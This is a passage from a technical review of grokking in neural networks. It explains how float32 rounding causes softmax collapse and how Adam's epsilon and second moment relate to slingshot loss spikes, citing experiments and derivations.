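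Maaz also checked the prediction in PyTorch with a program that tests on random inputs whether the derivatives of each softmax output sum to zero. In float64 the test failed for the logits 0 and 37. The derivative of the larger output with respect to its own logit was exactly zero, while its derivative with respect to the other logit was about −8.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. With two classes the margin is the difference between the logits, and 37 is the first whole number above the predicted 36.7.

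Liu and colleagues give a threshold of 23 ln 2 ≈ 16 for float32, which differs from 16.6 because of a factor of two in their rounding limit. Their threshold applies to the gap between the correct logit and the largest wrong logit, so it does not depend on the number of classes.

Suppose there are 113 classes and the correct logit is 16 above each of 112 equal wrong logits. Each wrong class contributes exp(−16) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, and together they contribute 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, about 200 times the float32 limit. The margin is 16 − ln 112 ≈ 11.3, and the gradient is still accurate to about 1%. The correct class's gradient rounds to zero when the gap reaches 16.6 + ln 112 ≈ 21.4. In a trained network the wrong logits are unequal, and the required gap to the largest of them is between 16.6 and 21.4.

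This calculation assumes that the program adds up the terms for the wrong classes before it adds the 1. If it instead adds them one at a time to a total that already contains the 1, each term has to exceed the limit on its own, and all 112 disappear at a gap of 16.6. The gap that matters is then the one to the largest wrong logit. Programs that add the terms in groups fall between the two cases.

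The margin at which collapse occurs also depends on other details of the code. According to Liu and colleagues, PyTorch adds the largest logit back to the logarithm and stores the result as one number. If that logit is between 8 and 16, neighbouring float32 numbers are about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ apart. A logarithm smaller than half that distance is lost to rounding, so collapse occurs at a smaller margin of about 14.6.

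A change in the code can also delay the disappearance of the gradient. Prieto and colleagues found that a simple rewrite of PyTorch's log-softmax, without the official GPU code, could let networks keep learning after the loss reached exactly zero. They attribute this to how PyTorch computes gradients when the programmer has not supplied a formula. One possible reason is that automatic differentiation also sends a gradient through the subtraction of the largest logit. This contribution is zero in exact arithmetic, but after collapse it equals minus the sum of the remaining wrong-class gradients, which is the value the correct class should have received.

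Rounding already distorts the gradient shortly before the cliff. In float32, with the standard steps, the gradient of the correct logit behaves as follows.

| Margin | Exact gradient | Gradient in float32 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4.54 × 10⁻⁵ | −4.54 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 15 | −3.06 × 10⁻⁷ | −3.58 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 16 | −1.13 × 10⁻⁷ | −1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 16.6 | −6.2 × 10⁻⁸ | −1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 17 | −4.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |

Between margins of about 15.5 and 16.6, the computed gradient stays at −1.19 × 10⁻⁷, the smallest nonzero magnitude it can take. By the end of that range it is nearly twice the true gradient, and at larger margins it is zero.

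### Test accuracy stops rising when collapse begins

Each training example collapses separately. In the last layer, each class has its own row of weights, and an example changes the row of class k in proportion to the k-th entry of its gradient with respect to the logits. A collapsed example no longer changes the row of its correct class, though it still pushes down the logits of the wrong classes. Examples that haven't collapsed still contribute normally, so the effect on the network depends on how many have collapsed.

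Prieto and colleagues measured that share at every epoch while training a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on addition modulo 113, without weight decay. They varied the size of the training set, from 40% to 70% of all pairs, and the precision of the softmax calculation. With enough data, test accuracy began to rise without any regularisation, but stopped rising when collapse set in. Collapse came earlier in float32 than in float64, and test accuracy ended lower. In float16, collapse came earlier still and test accuracy was lower again. Smaller training sets also led to earlier collapse. With 40% of the pairs, collapse came before test accuracy had improved, so the network memorised the training data and never grokked.

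The timing within a single run is weak evidence that collapse causes the stall, because the growing margins that produce collapse also make every gradient tiny, which might stop learning by itself. Comparing precisions gives stronger evidence. With the same task, network and optimizer, test accuracy in float64 kept rising past the point where it had stopped in float32. If small gradients alone were the cause, both runs would have stopped at about the same point.

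The effect of dataset size is harder to interpret because more training pairs make memorisation harder, which should postpone collapse, but also contain more information about the rule for addition. So a network might generalise further with 70% of the pairs than with 40% even if its arithmetic were exact.

Switching to float64 did not help the runs trained on 40% of the pairs. This is compatible with the theory, because Adam reaches the float64 cliff fairly soon after the float32 one. Under plain gradient descent, each extra unit of margin takes about e times as long as the one before, so the float64 cliff is roughly 2²⁹, or 500 million, times as many steps away as the float32 cliff. Adam rescales the shrinking gradients, so in the earlier two-weight example it raises the margin by 0.003 per step at a learning rate of 10⁻³. It then covers the 20 units between the cliffs in about 6,700 steps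 if its ε is negligible. A network that takes longer than that to learn the rule would stall in float64 too.

These runs alone cannot show that the network would have generalised from 40% of the pairs without rounding errors. Better evidence is that the same kind of network did grok when the softmax was replaced with a function that avoids collapse.

### Networks that generalise despite collapse

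Softmax collapse does not always prevent generalisation. Barron and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 31 with weight decay and computed the standard cross-entropy in several formats. In bf16, the average final margin was 5.1, 5.6 and 5.8 for three settings of Adam's ε, close to the predicted cliff of 5.5. In float64, the same settings gave margins of 17.9, 27.4 and 30.1. The cliff evidently limited margin growth in bf16, but the bf16 networks still reached an average test accuracy of 93% to 95%, compared with 97% to 100% in float64.

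Weight decay can explain why these networks did not stall completely. It keeps shrinking the weights after an example has collapsed, which reduces the margin until rounding no longer removes the gradient of the correct class. In the runs of Prieto and colleagues, nothing reduced the margins in this way.

*What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) reports a case that is harder to explain. Its experiments kept the weight norm fixed throughout training. In one set of runs modulo 59 with a norm of 62, no examples collapsed, and the median network grokked after 12,750 steps in float32 and 12,160 in float64. With a norm of 68, the collapse rate in float32 was 31%. The float32 networks grokked after about 25,400 steps, while the float64 networks had not grokked after 60,000.

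The paper treats the float32 transition as an artefact of rounding and leaves it out of its main analysis. The transition still shows that partial collapse can coincide with faster generalisation. A fixed norm limits the size of the margins, which may have kept collapse from spreading to the remaining examples. Their gradients could then have kept improving the network, and the rounding errors may have happened to move the weights in a helpful direction. Only one setting was affected, so it is hard to tell whether these explanations are right. The stall seems to require collapse across most of the training set, with nothing to reverse it.

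### Cutting off the correct-class signal on purpose

Collapse removes only the correct logit's part of an example's gradient, so it is not obvious that collapse should stop learning. The remaining gradient still pushes the wrong logits down, which also raises the margin, and the combined strength of this push equals that of the lost upward push on the correct logit.

To test whether losing the correct-class gradient is enough to stop learning, Prieto and colleagues removed it at epoch 6000 from a training run that generalised when left unmodified. Learning stopped after the intervention, much as it had in the runs where collapse occurred naturally. The intervention did not depend on rounding or on the size of the margins, so the result supports the claim that generalisation needs the correct-class gradient.

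The test multiplies the correct logit by zero at every step. This blocks the logit's gradient but also changes the loss, so the test does not cleanly isolate the effect of blocking that gradient. With logits of 9, −9 and −9, for example, the softmax receives 0, −9 and −9, and the gradient on each wrong logit rises from 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, a factor of about 8,000. In natural collapse, the wrong-class gradients stay tiny.

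Learning may therefore have stopped partly because the wrong-class gradients became too strong. A closer imitation of collapse would leave the logits unchanged and set only the computed gradient of the correct class to zero. That experiment could show that losing this gradient can stop generalisation, but the comparison between float32 and float64 is still needed to show that rounding removes it in ordinary training.

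### The same stall without Adam

All the runs on precision and dataset size used an adaptive optimizer. Adam tends towards different solutions from gradient descent, so the stall might have been specific to Adam. Prieto and colleagues therefore repeated some of the experiments with stochastic gradient descent, dividing the learning rate at each step by the norm of the full gradient, and softmax collapse again stopped grokking.

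Dividing the gradient by its norm makes every step the same length, however small the gradient. Without this change, training would take too long to reach collapse. In the two-weight example, plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 takes more than three million steps to raise the margin from 10 to the point where float32 rounding removes the correct class's gradient. With normalised steps of length 10⁻³, it takes about 3,000.

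The result also rules out shrinking steps as the cause of the stall. Normalised steps do not shrink as long as any part of the gradient is nonzero, so the weights moved just as far after collapse as before, yet test accuracy stopped improving. The steps must have stopped pointing in a useful direction, as one would expect if rounding had removed the correct class's contribution to the gradient and left only those of the wrong classes.

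### Updates too small to change the weights

Absorption in the weight updates can stop plain gradient descent even when the softmax gradient is accurate. In float32, an update smaller than about 3 × 10⁻⁸ leaves a weight between 0.5 and 1 unchanged.

Whether this happens before or after softmax collapse depends on the learning rate. At a learning rate of 10⁻³, an update of 3 × 10⁻⁸ corresponds to a gradient of 3 × 10⁻⁵. For a single example with features of about 1, the gradient falls to that size at a margin of roughly 10, long before softmax collapse. At a learning rate of 1, the margin would have to reach about 17, slightly past the point of collapse. Smaller weights can be changed by smaller updates because floating-point numbers are more closely spaced at smaller magnitudes.

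Prieto and colleagues observed this error in a network they trained on 30% of the pairs modulo 113. The share of absorbed updates rose while the number of gradients that were exactly zero stayed about the same. So most of the affected weights still had a gradient, but the step it produced was too small to change the weight.

This error prevented them from demonstrating grokking with plain gradient descent. In exact arithmetic, longer training could compensate for small gradients, but an update lost to rounding has no effect, however often the optimizer repeats it. Computing the softmax in float64 would not help either, because the rounding happens in the weights. Training would need more precise weights or the larger steps of Adam or normalised gradient descent. With those two optimizers, softmax collapse is usually the first obstacle.

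### Large initial weights on MNIST

In modular addition, the margins have to grow for some time before rounding removes the gradient of the correct class. In a well-known experiment that produces grokking on images, they start much closer to that point. Prieto and colleagues repeated this experiment with cross-entropy on 200 training images of handwritten digits from MNIST, multiplying the initial weights by 100.

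In a network with three weight matrices and no biases, multiplying all the weights by 100 multiplies every logit by a million. A misclassified image then still has a gradient of normal size, because the network assigns high probability to the wrong class. But a small change to the weights can move the margin from far below zero to far above 16.6 in a single step, so the example goes from misclassified to collapsed without passing through the range where its gradient would be small but accurate.

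The measurements fit this explanation. The share of collapsed examples approached 100% from the start of training. Without weight decay, it eventually reached 100% and test accuracy stopped improving. With weight decay, the weight norm fell, the share of collapsed examples dropped below 100%, and test accuracy rose again.

*Omnigrok* obtained a rise from chance to high test accuracy under squared error by scaling the initial weights. Prieto and colleagues note that this does not seem possible with cross-entropy, and suggest that early softmax collapse is the reason.

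This experiment shows how weight decay can restart training after a collapse. If the gaps between logits exceed about 103, even the gradients of the wrong classes underflow to zero, and only weight decay still changes the weights. It shrinks them until the gradients reappear. But the weight norm falls at the same time, so the result fits equally well with theories that a network generalises once its norm is small enough. Changing the precision would do little to separate the two explanations here, because margins in the hundreds are far above the threshold at which the correct class's gradient rounds to zero, even in float64.

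## The slingshot effect and the explanations that look to the optimizer

The best-known division run of Power and colleagues eventually generalised, even though it had no weight decay to undo a softmax collapse. When Thilak and colleagues repeated that experiment, the loss jumped repeatedly before the network generalised. Each jump was part of a repeating cycle in the weights, called the slingshot effect.

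### Norm growth, spike and plateau

Their network was a two-layer transformer with a width of 128, four attention heads and about 450,000 weights. They trained it on division modulo 97 with Adam (η = 10⁻³, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.98, ε = 10⁻⁸), in batches of 512 equations. It fitted the training data near step 300, but its accuracy on the held-out equations began to improve only after 10⁵ steps. The loss on those equations fell, then rose, then dropped quickly towards zero.

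Thilak and colleagues tracked the norm of the last layer, which turns the network's features into logits. Once the network classified every training example correctly, this norm grew rapidly while the training loss stayed very low. Then the network suddenly misclassified some training examples, and the loss spiked. The norm plateaued while the loss fluctuated wildly. Later the loss settled and the norm began to grow again. A run usually contained several such cycles.

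Naïve loss minimisation explains why the norm rises, but not why the growth ends in a spike. In Soudry and colleagues' theory of plain gradient descent on a linear classifier, the norm grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, without cycles.

Thilak and colleagues measured the relative change in each layer's features h from one step to the next, ‖hₙ₊₁ − hₙ‖ / ‖hₙ‖, to see whether the network was still learning anything new. The features hardly changed while the norm grew, and changed rapidly at the transition to the plateau. Test accuracy also tended to jump around these transitions. So training mostly scaled up the last layer between spikes, and the network's internal representation changed mainly around the spikes.

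### Which networks and optimizers show the effect

Slingshots also occur in tasks other than division. Thilak and colleagues trained the same transformer on 18 datasets of arithmetic operations, and all 18 runs had slingshots and generalised. They also saw the effect on small samples of CIFAR-10, where a vision transformer went through five clear cycles on 1,000 images. Convolutional and fully connected networks also had slingshots on 200 images, as did a network with six linear layers, so the effect requires neither attention nor ReLU.

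The choice of optimizer mattered more. On the same 200 images, the linear network had slingshots with AdamW and with RMSProp, a relative of Adam that keeps only the second moment, but not with gradient descent. For division, Thilak and colleagues ran stochastic gradient descent with momentum at learning rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 for 1.5 million steps, three times as long as Adam, and saw neither spikes nor generalisation.

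No slingshots appeared with Adagrad either, although it also divides each update by the square root of past squared gradients. Adagrad adds up these squares over the whole run, so its divisor can never shrink, whereas Adam and RMSProp use a running average in which old gradients fade, so their divisors can. This suggests that a shrinking divisor is part of the cause. But Adagrad's growing divisor also makes its steps smaller and smaller, so the network may not have reached the stage at which slingshots begin.

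To test whether slingshots coincide with better test accuracy, Thilak and colleagues trained a 12-layer vision transformer on 10,000 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images at three learning rates and recorded when each run reached its highest test accuracy. Most runs peaked after the first slingshot had begun, though some peaked earlier. The comparison is weak, because a run whose test accuracy rose slowly throughout for some unrelated reason would also peak after the first slingshot began.

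### Raising Adam's ε removes the spikes and the grokking

When the training loss is very low, the gradients are small and ε makes up a noticeable part of Adam's divisor. Thilak and colleagues therefore repeated the division run with different values of ε. Smaller values gave more slingshots and earlier grokking. With the largest value, 10⁻⁵, there were no slingshots, and the network had not generalised after 500,000 updates. Every network that grokked also had slingshots. Liu and colleagues later confirmed that larger values of ε suppress the spikes. In their runs, ε = 10⁻⁶ made them rarer and ε = 10⁻⁵ eliminated them.

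Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2024) maintain in *The Slingshot Effect*, the journal version of the work, that grokking without regularisation occurs almost only with slingshots. Their networks could generalise without a clear slingshot when trained with weight decay, or with normalised features and classifier weights.

The sweep shows a correlation between spikes and grokking. It would show that spikes cause grokking only if ε affected generalisation through the spikes alone, but ε also determines how fast a network learns from small gradients, with or without spikes.

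A classifier with one weight shows how strong this second effect is. Suppose its only training example has a feature of 1, so the margin m equals the weight and the gradient's magnitude is about exp(−m). Adam then raises the margin by about η exp(−m) / (exp(−m) + ε) per step. When the gradient is far below ε, Adam behaves like plain gradient descent with a learning rate of η/ε. The table gives the figures for η = 10⁻³.

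| ε | η/ε | Margin at which the gradient equals ε | Steps to raise the margin from 14 to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 100,000 | 18.4 | about 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 16.1 | about 1,200 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 13.8 | about 3,100 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 11.5 | about 22,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10 | 9.2 | about 208,000 |

At the default ε, the margin reaches the float32 precision limit at 16.6 before ε slows it much. At ε = 10⁻⁵, Adam is already more than 20 times slower between margins of 14 and 15. Training a real network averages gradients from thousands of examples, and many of these gradients partly cancel, so the slowdown can begin earlier. The slowdown affects changes in the direction of the weights as well as their scale, which would explain why a large ε stopped grokking in some of the runs by Prieto and colleagues.

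So a large ε can suppress grokking by removing spikes that would have helped or by making the useful updates too small. It may also keep the margins below the precision cliff, so that the conditions for a spike never arise. All three explanations fit the sweep and another measurement by Thilak and colleagues, who compared the weights of the layers before the classifier with their initial values. These weights had turned much further in runs with ε = 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁷, which had slingshots, than in runs with 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴, which had none. Either the spikes or thousands of ordinary steps, which are larger when ε is small, could have turned them.

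The 10⁻⁵ limit doesn't hold for every task. Thilak and colleagues also trained a four-layer network on synthetic data with eight classes, in which only 3 of the 128 input dimensions carried information. This network reached its highest validation accuracy with ε = 10⁻⁵ and still had slingshots. The value of ε that suppresses them evidently depends on the size of the gradients in the task.

A better test would keep ε at its default and raise it only when a spike begins, so learning between spikes would continue at its normal speed.

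### Curvature and the condition 2ε/μ

Thilak and colleagues proposed that the norm grows until the loss surface becomes too curved for Adam, which then throws the weights into a different region. They illustrated the idea with a quadratic loss and a version of Adam that has no running averages.

In one dimension, let the loss be ½ae², where a is the curvature and e is the distance of the weight from the minimum. The gradient is ae. With μ for the learning rate, as in their derivation, the update is

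e ← e − μ ae / (|ae| + ε) = (1 − μa / (|ae| + ε)) e

The weight moves closer to the minimum if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, which requires μa / (|ae| + ε) < 2. The divisor is smallest at the minimum, where only ε remains. The condition therefore holds at every distance if

a < 2ε/μ

With many weights, the curvature is a matrix A, and the condition becomes ‖A‖ < 2ε/μ, where ‖A‖ is the largest eigenvalue of A, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction.

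For ε = 10⁻⁸ and μ = 10⁻³, Adam's curvature limit is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Plain gradient descent with the same learning rate is stable at curvatures up to 2/μ = 2,000, which is a hundred million times higher. Raising ε to 10⁻⁵ lifts Adam's limit to 0.02. Thilak and colleagues therefore expected a larger ε to remove the slingshots, and it did.

But in this model, breaking the condition produces a small oscillation rather than a spike. The factor equals −1 when |ae| + ε = μa/2, at a distance of μ/2 − ε/a from the minimum. The weight ends up jumping between two points, each about half a learning rate from the minimum. With a = 1 and the default settings, that distance is 0.0005 and the loss is about 10⁻⁷. The calculation explains why Adam does not settle down, but another mechanism has to turn the small oscillation into a violent jump.

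The effect of the learning rate is also evidence against this account. A smaller μ raises the limit 2ε/μ, so it should make slingshots rarer. But Liu and colleagues tried learning rates from 10⁻² down to 10⁻⁵ and found that training was much more prone to slingshots at the smaller ones. They suggest that small learning rates may lead a network to more sharply curved regions, which could reconcile this result with the condition, though the condition alone does not predict it.

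To test the idea on real networks, Thilak and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss in the direction of each update. On modular addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, the curvature peaked briefly whenever the norm stopped growing. This timing is hard to interpret because any network that starts to misclassify its training examples will show a peak in curvature, whatever caused the errors. With two classes, the curvature of the cross-entropy with respect to the margin is q(1 − q), where q is the probability of the correct class. It rises from about 10⁻⁷ at a margin of 16 to 0.25 at a margin of zero. The peak therefore supports the account only if it begins before the loss rises.

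### The edge of stability

The argument is inspired by a known behaviour of plain gradient descent. On a quadratic loss with curvature a, gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηa at each step, so it is stable as long as a < 2/η. In neural networks, the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the training loss in any direction, tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η. It then hovers there while the loss oscillates but keeps falling over longer periods. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

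Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, found a counterpart for Adam. Because Adam divides the update of each weight by √v̂ + ε, it responds to curvature that this divisor has rescaled. The largest eigenvalue of the rescaled curvature matrix is the preconditioned sharpness. Adam's averaging of gradients also changes the threshold. With the divisor held fixed at d, the distance from the minimum of a one-dimensional quadratic follows

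eₙ₊₁ = [(1 + β₁) − (1 − β₁)ηa/d] eₙ − β₁eₙ₋₁

At the edge of stability, the distance changes sign at every step but keeps its size, so eₙ₊₁ = eₙ₋₁ = −eₙ. Substituting this gives

a/d = 2(1 + β₁) / ((1 − β₁)η)

which is 38/η for β₁ = 0.9. Cohen and colleagues trained networks on full batches of CIFAR-10 images, and the preconditioned sharpness rose to about this value and stayed there. The result held for different learning rates and values of β₁ and β₂, and in convolutional networks.

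Instability keeps gradient descent out of regions with high curvature, but Adam can enter them, which matters late in training. When the gradients grow, the divisor in Adam's update grows too, so the steps shrink and training becomes stable again at the higher curvature.

Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, analysed this as negative feedback. Below the threshold, the gradients shrink and the second moment decays, which raises the preconditioned curvature. Above it, the weights overshoot and the gradients and second moment grow, which lowers the preconditioned curvature. They proved that, for simple quadratic losses, this feedback pushes Adam back towards the threshold from below, and in most cases from above. It operates only if the curvature exceeds 38ε/η for β₁ = 0.9, or 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ at the default ε and a learning rate of 10⁻³. At lower curvatures, the steps are too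 small to overshoot even when the second moment has decayed to zero. This is Thilak and colleagues' condition with momentum included, which raises the limit by a factor of 19.

In Fong and Yang's experiments, consecutive gradients near the threshold pointed in nearly opposite directions. If slingshots come from the same instability, these reversals should appear in the steps before a spike.

There are two reasons to doubt that they do. The first is that Adagrad also trained at its edge of stability in the experiments of Cohen and colleagues but produced no slingshots in those of Thilak and colleagues. The tasks were different, but the comparison suggests that reaching the edge is not enough to produce slingshots.

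Liu and colleagues raise the other objection, which concerns the loss. They prove that the largest curvature of the cross-entropy goes to zero as the predicted probabilities approach the correct labels, if the network's derivatives stay bounded. They conclude that late in training the curvature is far below the threshold of 2/η.

This argument is less decisive for Adam, because the gradient also goes to zero and Adam's divisor shrinks with it. In the classifier with one weight, a feature of size x gives a gradient of about x exp(−m) and a curvature of about x² exp(−m), so the ratio of curvature to gradient is about x, however large the margin. In a deep network, the corresponding quantity for one example is the sum of the absolute values of the margin's slopes with respect to each weight. This sum could be large in a transformer with 450,000 weights.

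The objection becomes stronger once the gradients are well below ε, because the divisor then stops shrinking while the curvature continues to fall. The network is safe from this instability when the curvature drops below 3.8 × 10⁻⁴. If the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights has norm 1, the curvature reaches that threshold at a margin of about 7.9. If the norm is 100, it does so at about 17.1, slightly past the float32 precision cliff. So curvature might still matter when collapse begins, depending on how sensitive the margins are to the weights. Settling this would require measuring the preconditioned curvature just before a slingshot.

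### An outdated second moment

An oscillation can grow into a spike if Adam's divisor reacts too late. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* using the quadratic loss ½θ², whose curvature is 1 everywhere. Gradient descent converges on this loss at any learning rate below 2. With Adam, at much smaller learning rates, the loss fell steadily for a while and then suddenly spiked. Because the curvature is constant, the spike had to come from the optimizer and not from the loss surface becoming sharper.

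For different learning rates, the spike began when η/√v̂ reached about 38, the value derived above. A smaller learning rate only delayed the spike, because the second moment kept decaying until the ratio reached that value. Bai and colleagues also proved that, for Adam without momentum on this loss, common learning-rate decay schedules cannot guarantee stability when β₂ is close enough to 1.

In one run with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, the preconditioned curvature crossed the threshold at epoch 782 and the gradients began to grow. The second moment v continued to shrink, however, because each update keeps 99% of its old value and adds only 1% of the current squared gradient, which was still tiny compared with v. As a result, √v fell by about 0.5% per step, as it would have with no gradient at all. The gradient did not become large enough to reverse the decay and restore stability until epoch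 845.

During those 63 steps, √v fell by about 27%, which put the curvature about 37% above the threshold. By the recurrence above, the distance from the minimum then roughly triples at every step, so even a modest delay in the divisor leads to a sharp spike. With β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.5, the second moment adjusted almost immediately, and there was only a small, steady oscillation.

For networks with many weights, Bai and colleagues define the matrix

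Ĥ = ((1 − β₁) / (1 + β₁)) diag(1 / (√v̂ + ε)) H

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The optimizer becomes unstable when the largest eigenvalue of Ĥ exceeds 2/η. This is the threshold of Cohen and colleagues in another form, with the effect of momentum moved into the matrix.

Instability in one direction does not raise the loss immediately, because the loss may still be falling in others. For a step of gradient descent along the gradient g, the change in the loss is approximately

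−η‖g‖² + ½η² g·Hg

This is positive when g·Hg / ‖g‖², the curvature along the gradient, exceeds 2/η. For Adam, Bai and colleagues replace H with Ĥ and use the result to predict spikes. They tested it on a small network fitting sin(x) + sin(4x). The largest eigenvalue of Ĥ exceeded 2/η at ten time steps, but there were only seven spikes, all when the curvature along the gradient also exceeded 2/η.

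A second network, which fitted a function of 50 variables, crossed the eigenvalue threshold at epoch 179 but did not spike until epoch 184, when the curvature along the gradient also crossed it. Raising ε to 0.1 at that point prevented the spike. This is the kind of targeted intervention that the division experiment lacks, though Bai and colleagues performed it on a task without grokking.

Bai and colleagues also tested language models. A transformer with about 10 million weights had seven spikes on a synthetic reasoning task. Before each spike, the second moment in parts of the network shrank by a factor of exactly β₂ (0.999) per step. Random batches made the curvature too noisy to predict spikes from single steps, so they predicted a spike only when the curvature stayed above 2/η for three steps in a row. This criterion matched all seven spikes. In a model with 187 million weights trained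 on 100 billion tokens of text, lower values of β₂ made spikes less frequent.

These experiments are strong evidence that an outdated second moment can cause loss spikes, but weaker evidence about slingshots, since none of them involves a network that has memorised its data and later generalises. The proofs cover only a one-dimensional quadratic, and Bai and colleagues say that in large models the shape of the loss surface probably contributes too.

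Slingshots also respond to β₂ differently from the spikes that Bai and colleagues studied. Lowering β₂ reduces those spikes, but slingshots are common at 0.98 and 0.95, and Liu and colleagues still saw them at 0.9. Thilak and colleagues saw slingshots on their synthetic data with both β₁ and β₂ set to zero. With those settings, Adam has no memory of past gradients that could be out of date, and Bai and colleagues expect only oscillations.

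The constant ε is a possible explanation. Without running averages, each step is ηg / (|g| + ε). While the gradients are far below ε, the weights hardly move. If the gradients of many weights then rise above ε together, those weights suddenly move by nearly the full learning rate. This abrupt change in step size does not depend on past gradients.

### The first step after a long quiet period

How large can Adam's step be when a gradient returns after a long absence? Suppose both running averages have decayed to practically zero and the new gradient is g. After one update, the first moment is (1 − β₁)g and the second is (1 − β₂)g². If ε is negligible, the size of the step is

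η (1 − β₁) / √(1 − β₂)

Kingma and Ba's original Adam paper gives η(1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂) as a bound on the step when the gradient has always been zero until now. With the default values, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, this equals √10 η ≈ 3.2η, compared with the usual step of η for a steady gradient. The step is larger because the second moment takes in the new gradient more slowly than the first, so the divisor is temporarily too small.

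If the gradient keeps the same value, the steps grow further before their size returns to η. The table gives the step sizes as multiples of η.

| β₂ (with β₁ = 0.9) | First step | Fifth step | Largest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3.16 | 5.80 | 6.57, at step 12 |
| 0.98 | 0.71 | 1.32 | 1.55, at step 14 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 1.10, at step 20 |

The factor of √10 thus depends on the default β₂. At the values Thilak and colleagues used, 0.98 for arithmetic and 0.95 for most of the image experiments, the first step is smaller than usual. Other sequences of gradients cannot change this result much. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) derives an upper limit for any single step after long training of 10η for β₂ = 0.999 and about 1.41η for 0.95. The same formula gives about 2.2η for 0.98. Unusually large steps may make slingshots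 worse at the default settings, but slingshots also occur where such steps are impossible.

The step during a slingshot is large mainly in comparison with the steps just before it. Liu and colleagues worked this out for β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95. They took the average gradient before the spike, about 3 × 10⁻⁹, and assumed that it suddenly rose to 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. The first moment is then

0.9 × 3 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁸

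and the square root of the second moment is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁸. With ε = 10⁻⁸ in the divisor, the update is about 4 × 10⁻⁴. In the classifier layer of their network, the updates at the spike did cluster around plus and minus 4 × 10⁻⁴, while the average update beforehand had been about 10⁻⁵.

The calculation matches the size of the update at the spike but not before it. A steady gradient of 3 × 10⁻⁹ would have produced updates of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, more than 20 times the measured 10⁻⁵. Updates that small correspond to a steady gradient of about 10⁻¹⁰, so most weights probably had gradients much smaller than the average, or gradients that kept changing sign.

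An update of 4 × 10⁻⁴ is less than half of a normal Adam step at this learning rate, and early in training such steps do no harm. Late in training, the features are much larger. Liu and colleagues report that the norm of the feature vector grew to about 100. If such a vector has 128 entries of equal size, changing every weight of one class by 4 × 10⁻⁴ can shift that class's logit by 0.45, compared with 0.0045 for a feature norm of 1. Changes in the earlier layers and further steps in the same direction add to the shift.

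Liu and colleagues also tested whether a large response to small gradients is enough to start a spike without Adam. They trained a network with Adam until the loss was exactly zero, then switched to plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 10⁵, which equals Adam's ceiling of η/ε at its usual settings. The loss spiked at about the same epoch as in the run that kept Adam, but the network never recovered. In the Adam run, the second moment grew after the spike, which reduced the steps and let the cycle start again.

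This explains why Thilak and colleagues found no slingshots with gradient descent at ordinary learning rates. A spike starts only when a step is very large relative to the gradient, which in gradient descent requires a very high learning rate.

### Why would the gradient vanish and return?

An optimizer that magnifies small gradients can turn a slight disturbance into a spike, but something has to cause the disturbance. On a quadratic loss, it comes from overshooting the minimum, since the gradient vanishes as the weights approach the minimum and returns when they pass it. Cross-entropy has no such minimum at finite weights to overshoot, and in exact arithmetic the growing logits only shrink the gradients further.

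A large gradient can return only if the margins of some already-learned examples fall again. Weight decay could cause this by shrinking the weights while the second moment decays, but Thilak and colleagues used no weight decay in their division runs. Instability at high curvature could also cause it, if the preconditioned curvature is still high enough at that stage. Liu and colleagues propose a different cause, in how the loss is computed. In their account, the wrong-class gradients that survive softmax collapse start a feedback loop, called numerical feature inflation, that eventually pushes some margins back below the precision cliff.

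## How rounding errors set off the loss spikes

Nanda and colleagues found the first sign that numerical precision affects the spikes, before anyone had described softmax collapse. They saw strong slingshots in two-layer transformers trained on modular addition, and could induce them in a one-layer network by lowering the precision of the loss calculation. Many gradients then rounded to zero, and the team suspected that the larger differences in scale between gradients destabilized adaptive optimizers.

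Later papers treated this as firmer evidence than it was. *Let Me Grok for You* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) credits Nanda and colleagues with the advice to use float64 against slingshots, but its own experiments kept float32 to save computation. Liu and colleagues cite that paper as having found that float64 helps, though they then tested this themselves.

### Float64 in the loss calculation alone

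The spikes disappeared when Liu and colleagues trained entirely in float64, and also when they kept the network in float32 and used float64 only for the logits in the loss calculation. So the rounding error that sets off the spikes occurs in the loss calculation, not in the weights, the features or the optimizer's updates.

Float64 also has a precision cliff, at a margin of 36.7, but Adam rarely reaches it because its steps shrink once the gradients fall below ε. At the default ε, Adam would need about 87 billion steps to reach it in the earlier one-weight classifier. Barron and colleagues lowered ε to 10⁻¹⁶, which brought the cliff within reach, and training with the standard loss then broke down in float64 as well. The point of failure therefore shifts with the precision cliff, as expected if rounding error is the cause.

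Liu and colleagues also limited the gap between the largest and smallest logit to 100, so that no exponential could underflow in float32. The spikes persisted, which leaves absorption as the relevant error. In another experiment, they trained a narrow network, with a hidden width of 20, and saw spikes both early and late in training. Switching to float64 removed only the late spikes. The early ones occurred while the curvature of the loss was still high, so they probably came from the edge of stability.

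### The mean classifier weight starts to drift

After softmax collapse, the gradient entries no longer sum to zero. In the earlier example with logits 9, −9 and −9, they sum to 3.05 × 10⁻⁸ in float32. Liu and colleagues trace the loss spikes to this small positive sum.

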